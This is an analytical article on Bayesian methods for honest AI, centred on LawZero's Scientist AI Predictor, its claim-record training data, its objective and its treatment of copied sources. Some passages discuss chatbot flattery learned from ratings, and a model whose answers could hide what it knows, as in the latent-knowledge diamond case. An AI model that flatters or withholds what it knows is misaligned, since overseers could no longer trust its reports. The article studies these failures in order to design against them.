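In the same example, adding copies of the candidate with a mean of 4 gives that candidate more prior probability, so with 15 data points the Bayesian average gets worse with every copy, while the stacked prediction doesn't change. This matters for explanations in words because a sampler can express one idea in dozens of ways, and a sum over sentences counts each wording separately.

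Stacking improves predictions, but its weights are not probabilities that the explanations are true. For the bus, any mixture of 34.6% and 37.9% predicts too few late days, so stacking would give all the weight to the driver shortage. If the scorer had instead overestimated the effect of roadworks, at 65.4%, stacking would give roadworks a weight of 0.44, because that mixture predicts lateness on exactly 50% of days. This would make the forecast perfect but leave the cause as uncertain as before. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats Yao and colleagues' caveat that a weighted average of the candidates cannot reproduce a truth that arose in some other way.

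Stacking needs known outcomes similar to the ones it will predict. Yao and colleagues found their approximation poor with fewer than about five data points per parameter. A question that arises only once, such as whether a particular plan has replaced a diamond with a fake, provides no such outcomes. Held-out data can also mislead if the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. Grünwald and van Ommen used held-out data to choose the learning rate, and this worked well with squared error but very badly with the logarithmic score, which Yao and colleagues recommend for stacking.

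### Choosing a more telling experiment

More data of the same kind made the bus posterior worse, but a different kind of data could correct it. Suppose the roadworks stop for 40 days and the bus is late on only 2 of them. The scorer gives a 5% probability of lateness on each of these days if roadworks were the cause, and 37.9% if the cause is a driver shortage. The 40 days therefore add about 12 nats in favour of roadworks, which raises their posterior from 0.00005 to 0.91. The two explanations now make such different predictions that an error of 0.05 nats a day hardly matters.

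Some AI systems for science work in this way. King's (2026) survey, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would discriminate among them, ran them with laboratory robotics and updated the hypotheses' probabilities based on the results. King distinguishes such machines from recent systems built on language models that generate ideas, run code and write papers but need not interact with the physical world. Those systems can still learn from existing datasets, but they can't test a hypothesis by changing something in the physical world and observing the result.

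Choosing a good experiment presupposes that the right explanation is among the candidates. If a predictive check rules out every candidate and no correction to the likelihoods helps, the system needs a new explanation. King considers getting a machine to invent concepts that its designers did not specify an unresolved challenge. A language model can at least propose explanations that nobody wrote down in advance, but the same network then has to supply their likelihoods.

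## LawZero's Scientist AI Predictor

LawZero's Scientist AI would also get its likelihoods from a network, and the same network would give the final answers. Its designers still expect those answers to be more honest than a language model's, because they would train the network to estimate which statements are true instead of which words people are likely to write next.

### How the proposal developed

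Bengio (2023) proposed basing quantitative guarantees of AI safety on Bayesian posteriors in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. He developed the idea the following year in a blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. In the post, explanations can be computer programs, and a program L bits long could have a prior proportional to 2^(−L). An AI that tracked all the plausible programs could stay safe by refusing any action that even one of them predicted would cause major harm.

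Bengio worried most about plausible explanations that the trained network misses, because drawing more samples from the network won't reveal them. Suppose two explanations each have a posterior probability of 0.5, and only one of them implies that a new solvent is toxic. If the network gives that explanation a probability of 0.0001, a thousand samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and their average will make the solvent look safe. Bengio was less concerned about spurious explanations, since they would only make the AI too cautious about harm. But they matter just as much for honesty, because they also distort the average.

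Bengio's remedy was to search beyond the network's own samples and include every published theory. A published theory has a high prior because a program can cite it instead of spelling it out, and picking one theory from a catalogue of a million takes only 20 bits. But a program can cite folklore just as briefly, so folklore gets a high prior too. Bengio expected the data to eliminate theories that don't fit, which works if the likelihoods are right, and he assumed that the data were not consistently wrong.

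In 2025, Bengio and colleagues divided the system into a world model, which generates causal theories, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. In their design, the system observes that someone made a statement and treats the statement's truth as a hidden cause of their making it.

LawZero wanted the Predictor's probabilities to apply to events rather than to the sentences that describe them. This would remove the penalty that language models put on wordy explanations.

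The short-term version of the 2025 plan would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses, and the long-term version would train a model from scratch. The design that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 follows the long-term version. Its central component is the Predictor, Q, a network that takes a question y and context x and estimates the posterior probability that y is true, written Q(y | x).

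### Recording claims as claims

Before training, every source must be converted into records, which are either factual records or claim records. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. A claim record states that a particular source said something, and gives the place and date. Bengio and colleagues use claim records by default. For example, a claim record can state that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upwards.

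An ordinary language model learns to reproduce the sentence "people use only a tenth of their brains" because it is common in print. The Predictor would instead train on records of magazines and films making the claim. It would have to explain why they made it, and the claim being true is only one possible reason.

The two kinds of marking error have very different costs. If a measurement ends up as a claim, it still counts as evidence, though with less force. But if a false claim X ends up as a factual record, the posterior conditions on it, and

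P(X | X, all the other data) = 1

No later evidence can lower that probability, which is a good reason to make claims the default. Bengio and colleagues also call for checks that flag suspicious observations.

LawZero sets out requirements for marking statements as facts or claims but gives no algorithm. Its examples suggest the marking would take judgement. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is marked as a fact, but scientific theories that people communicate are treated as claims. Even a temperature in a database is, strictly, a report by whoever entered it. If a language model did the marking, it could mark false statements as facts, and they would enter the dataset as certainties.

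Moral and other contested statements can also be included as claims, since everyone can agree that a person said "torture is wrong" even if they disagree about whether it is. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the Predictor would converge on moral truth. Their arguments for accuracy cover only statements that are definitely true or false.

### How the Predictor answers a question

The Predictor can answer in a single pass through the network, which gives the fast "system 1" estimate. The slower "system 2" estimate takes four steps:

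1. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes a few unobserved statements that bear on the question.
2. Q gives the probability that each statement is true, and the system draws truth values accordingly.
3. Q gives the probability of the answer under those truth values.
4. The system repeats this and averages the results.

With zᵢ for the statements and truth values in draw i, the average over m draws is

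(1/m) × Σᵢ Q(y | x, zᵢ)

Suppose the question is whether a parcel will arrive today, and a local radio station has reported that a bridge on the route is closed. The Explainer proposes the statement "the bridge is closed". Q gives this a probability of 0.75, and gives the parcel a 0.2 chance of arriving if the bridge is closed and 0.9 if it is open. With enough draws, the average approaches

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375

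If the fast answer was 0.8 because parcels usually arrive on time, the slow answer reflects something the fast answer left out.

All the probabilities in this calculation come from Q. The Explainer selects which statements to consider, but Bengio and colleagues call it "not an independent source of truth". They describe Q as a verifier of the Explainer's statements, yet Q also produces the answer that those statements support. If Q overestimates the radio station's reliability, it will both overestimate the chance that the bridge is closed and accept the argument that relies on the station.

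The slow answer can still be better than the fast one. Bengio and colleagues compare an explanation to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a quick look at the conjecture alone. The sketch makes existing information easier to use without adding evidence about the world, and the data-processing inequality allows this kind of gain.

Leaving a statement out doesn't necessarily bias the answer. If the Explainer's output doesn't mention a possible strike at the depot, Q's estimate of 0.9 for an open bridge should already allow for one. The omission matters when Q's quick estimate doesn't account for strikes but would have if the explanation had mentioned them.

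### Forecasts that change the outcome

Releasing an answer can make it wrong. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique, briefly raises, as a philosophical difficulty, the aim of building an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2025 proposal would ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI did not exist or had no influence. The 2026 design instead lets Q predict the effects of its own published answers, but prevents those effects from influencing its training.

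Let q be the published probability that a bakery will run out of bread. If reading the forecast leads more people to buy bread there, the actual probability might be 0.2 + 0.5q. Publishing a forecast of 0.2 would then raise the actual probability to 0.3, so the forecast would be too low. The consistent forecast is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Some questions have more than one consistent forecast. If savers panic when the published chance of a bank failing is above one half, either 0.1 or 0.9 might be accurate once published. The posterior correctly describes what each forecast would cause but doesn't determine which to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate code with explicit, audited rules that may select the safer forecast. So an accurate answer can reflect a choice about what should happen, although in this design people can inspect the rule behind it.

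### An objective with a single minimum

Training needs a penalty that is lowest when Q matches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues write Pₙ for the exact posterior after n records, and require an objective J with

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the predictor at this minimum as the one that fits the data and has a small description length.

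The requirement leaves no room for strategic answers, because exactly one set of answers has zero loss. This fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of honest answers as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Training must never reward an answer for its consequences, including user approval. This would remove a known cause of flattery in chatbots, which learn partly from people's ratings of their replies.

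Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may be mistaken, so a Predictor that matches it perfectly may still be poorly calibrated against the truth. If the prior is bad, statements to which both the posterior and the Predictor give a probability of 0.9 might be true only half the time.

LawZero doesn't give a formula for J, so it is unclear which likelihoods J would use. In the ideal version, each candidate explanation of the world is a causal program. The prior depends on the program's length, and the program determines the likelihood of every record, so the target would not depend on Q's estimates. But nobody can run every possible program, so a practical objective needs estimates. A GFlowNet's loss is also minimized at the posterior, but only the posterior defined by the scores it is given.

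If the estimates came from Q, training would compare Q's answers with one another. A consistent body of folklore could then have zero loss, just like a consistent body of truths. The requirement of a unique minimum rules out such an objective but doesn't provide a better one. The Predictor's developers will have to tie at least some of the likelihoods to measurements, computations or proofs.

### Three sources for one claim

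Marking a statement as a claim doesn't determine how much weight it should get. Suppose a radio station would report that a bridge is closed with probability 0.9 if it were closed and 0.3 if it were open, perhaps because the station sometimes confuses it with another bridge. A report then multiplies the odds that the bridge is closed by 0.9/0.3, or 3, so even odds become a posterior probability of 0.75.

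Suppose three stations report the closure. If they checked independently, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. If the second and third repeated the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. The table also covers cases where Q assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to both of them having copied the first.

| Reports of the closure | Odds that the bridge is closed | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
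| Three, certainly independent | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Three, with a 10% chance of copying | 13.7 to 1 | 0.93 |
| Three, with a 50% chance of copying | 5 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Three, certainly copied | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

The last four rows have identical records and differ only in Q's judgement about copying. Even a 10% chance of copying roughly halves the odds. The error from mistaking copies for independent reports grows with the number of reports. If Q treated ten copies as independent, the odds would come to about 59,000 to 1, when the correct odds were still 3 to 1.

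Popular misconceptions spread largely by copying. The marking step prevents the Predictor from treating a misconception as a fact just because it appears in print. But if Q counts each repetition as fresh evidence, the posterior will still give the misconception a probability close to 1. The dates and sources in the records could help Q identify copies, for example when later reports reproduce an unusual mistake from an earlier one, but many copies leave no such trace.

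Q also has to estimate how reliable each station is. If the dataset includes factual records of closures, such as readings from a traffic sensor, Q can compare each station's reports with them. Without such records, it has to infer both whether there was a closure and how reliable the stations are, and more than one combination may fit the reports.

Suppose four stations always agree about whether each bridge is open or closed, and two others always contradict them. One theory is that the four are right 90% of the time and the two are right 10% of the time. The opposite theory reverses these figures and the state of every bridge. If open and closed are equally likely in advance, the reports are equally probable under both theories.

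A prior belief that most stations are usually right would decide the matter in favour of the four. This seems sensible for bridges. But on a topic where most sources repeat the same mistake, that prior would favour the mistake, and more reports from the same sources wouldn't help.

### Reasons to expect more than imitation

In many fields, nearly all the available records are claims, so Q might learn what people say about medicine or history without learning what "X is true" means there. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include "X is true" among the statements it proposes whenever a record says that someone claimed X. Training then adjusts Q's probability for X according to how well X helps explain the records, even if nobody has ever observed X directly.

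This guarantees that Q evaluates whether the claim is true, but not that its answer is good. Q could learn that "X is true" is a poor guide to whether people say X, or learn to give "X is true" a high probability whenever many people say X.

Bengio and colleagues expect explanations that use facts to be more probable because facts compress the data. Suppose 20 people all report that a bridge is closed. A model that treats every report as a separate coin toss needs 20 bits to describe them. A model with one hidden fact, which each person reports correctly 90% of the time, needs 1 bit for the fact and about 3 bits for the reports. The second model therefore gives the reports about 64,000 times the probability that the first does.

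However, the hidden fact might equally be the content of a rumour that each person repeats 90% of the time. That model also needs about 4 bits. Compression is good evidence that the reports have a common cause, but the reports alone don't show whether that cause is the state of the bridge or the rumour. Since a rumour's existence is also a fact about the world, an explanation based on facts could still explain why people believe something false.

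Bengio and colleagues argue that the state of the world generally causes human beliefs, and that the truth of X has to fit with measurements, translations, contradictory claims and anything that follows from X. For example, a closed bridge affects traffic counts on nearby roads, while a false rumour of a closure might not. Such data can separate the two explanations if Q assigns the data accurate likelihoods under each. For an old claim about the brain, injuries to different regions serve the same purpose.

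The last reason concerns explanations that sound good but don't support their conclusions. Suppose Q's fast answer gives a solvent a 0.95 probability of being safe, and the Explainer offers the reason that it is chemically inert. Q gives this reason a probability of 0.9, but gives the solvent only a 0.6 chance of being safe if it is inert and 0.3 if it isn't. The average is then

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57

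The objective J would penalise the gap between 0.95 and 0.57. Q could close it by lowering the fast answer to 0.57. It could also raise its estimate of safety to 1 for an inert solvent and 0.5 for any other, which would give 0.95 by both routes. Records of inert solvents that proved harmful would count against the second option. Without such records, the penalty for inconsistency would not favour the first option over the second.

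### What Bengio and colleagues prove, require and assume

Bengio and colleagues distinguish formal results, which they label as propositions and theorems, from informal claims and assumptions. The table sorts the main steps in their argument for the predictor's accuracy this way.

| Step | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Every record has the right marking | Required | Conditions for the marking process, but no algorithm |
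| At least one candidate causal model is correct | Required | The language for models can express any known scientific theory |
| The data reveal enough about the causal model | Required | None beyond the requirement |
| J has the posterior as its only minimum | Required | No formula |
| The Explainer includes the truth of each claim | Required | Part of the design |
| Facts play a central part in the best explanations | Assumed | The compression argument |
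| Q understands statements as people intend them | Assumed | The language skills of existing models, and consistency across related statements |
| Q converges to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed | More computation should bring it closer |
| Unwarranted confidence becomes rare | Proved | Follows from convergence |

The requirement that some candidate be correct is unusual because a designer can't meet it through careful engineering. Bengio and colleagues make it plausible that a correct model is among the candidates by allowing models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or code. If none is correct, the posterior can concentrate on the nearest wrong one.

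A correct model may also need a lot of data before it becomes more probable than a shorter, wrong one. If it is 1,000 bits longer, its prior is 2^1000 times smaller. If it then describes each record with 0.01 fewer bits on average, it needs about 100,000 records to make up the difference. Until then, the exact posterior favours the wrong model, and a Predictor that reports that posterior is honest by definition.

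The proof about unwarranted confidence is short. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1. The Predictor fails if it gives an answer a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. In either case, Q and the posterior differ by more than 0.05. If Q converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, differences that large become vanishingly rare, so the failures do too.

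The argument for the Predictor's honesty therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that training converges. Bengio and colleagues note that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor can still give overconfident answers to rare questions. The Predictor is also judged against the posterior rather than against the truth, so if misjudged copying has pushed the posterior for a false claim to 0.97, a Predictor that also gives 0.97 passes.

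A separate part of the argument bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to cause a specified harm.

### Would an ensemble do as well?

Bayesian methods guarantee good predictions in unfamiliar cases only under certain conditions on the prior and the data, as critics of Bengio's proposals have pointed out in online discussions. Bengio and colleagues largely concede this in the 2026 design by stating its conditions as requirements. They add that their accuracy claims hold only with enough data and computation, and that the system should leave a margin for error and decline to answer when it is very uncertain. These precautions help with errors that show up as uncertainty, but a shared error can make the posterior confident, and then the precautions aren't triggered.

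Critics also doubt that an elaborate approximation to the posterior would beat an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of networks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* treats an ensemble as an approximation of that average. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Bengio's Alignment Proposal Towards a Cautious Scientist AI*, one participant recalled that ensembles of about four networks seemed to do better than a Bayesian method applied to features from a trained network. This is weak evidence, since the participant asked others to correct the claim if it was wrong.

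A small ensemble can't reliably detect small probabilities, even if its members are independent draws from the posterior. Suppose none of the members predicts that a solvent is toxic. With 100 members, we could be 95% confident that explanations predicting toxicity have less than 3% of the posterior. With four members, we could only be 95% confident that their share is below 53%. A direct estimate of the posterior could in principle detect much smaller probabilities, which would help if even a 1% chance of toxicity would change a decision.

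Very small probabilities may be hard to use, though. Some probability will always fall on odd hypotheses, such as one that predicts harm whenever people would find a situation confusing. A system that took every such hypothesis seriously would refuse to do almost anything.

Networks trained on the same text are also unlikely to be independent draws, since they can all miss the same explanation. The same risk would apply to the Predictor, since a single network scores all of its explanations. The Scientist AI differs from an ordinary ensemble mainly in its training content, where records are marked as facts or claims and the truth of each claim has to be inferred. Training an ensemble on the same records and comparing it with the Scientist AI would show whether the benefit comes from the records or from the better approximation to the posterior.

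### Knowledge that the Predictor doesn't express

Participants in the LessWrong discussion also argued that the proposal still has to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Being Bayesian does not ensure that a network will report that the diamond in the vault is fake, because the human simulator's answers are also coherent.

Bengio and colleagues reply that people can ask Q the question in two ways. Asking what someone would say should return the viewer's opinion, and asking whether the diamond is there should return Q's estimate of whether it is. The Explainer also has to produce its reasons in words, and Q has to assign each one a probability, which is used to compute the answer. An auditor can therefore see which statements the slow answer relies on.

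This works only if the factual form keeps its intended meaning. During training, "the diamond is in the vault" could come to mean "a careful viewer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". The two readings agree wherever careful viewers are right. Bengio and colleagues expect the second reading to compress the data less well, because it is more complicated and would conflict with related evidence. That is plausible if the dataset includes cases in which a careful viewer was wrong and a measurement showed the error. Without such cases, the choice between the readings depends on which one is simpler under the prior.

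They concede that their design only partly solves the problem. The network could hold beliefs in a form that the Explainer can't put into words. They also say that Q might "know" deductions that its answers never reveal, without violating their condition on unwarranted confidence. A Predictor could therefore meet that condition even if its hidden states supported a better answer than the one it gave, a gap Gekhman and colleagues found in language models. The definition of honesty compares Q's answers with the posterior, but not separately with what the network encodes.

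### Testing the design

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but Bengio and colleagues describe several that would test their assumptions. Researchers could ask the Predictor about the same statement as a fact and as something a person would say, and check whether the answers differ where they should. They could also check whether its answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated, and whether the factual form still works in fields where the training data contained almost nothing but claims.

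LawZero would not start the full system from a pretrained language model, but it suggests that fine-tuning one on marked records with the proposed training objective could provide early evidence about accuracy and safety. This experiment would be much cheaper and would let researchers compare the original model's direct answers with the fine-tuned model's.

As a further test based on the example of the three stations, researchers could plant false claims in the training records and vary how many sources repeat each one, while keeping the number of independent sources fixed. A Predictor that accounts for copying should assign a claim roughly the same probability whether 3 or 300 sources repeat it. If the probability rises with the number of copies, averaging over more of the Explainer's statements is unlikely to help, because Q would still be counting copies as independent evidence when it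 scored them.
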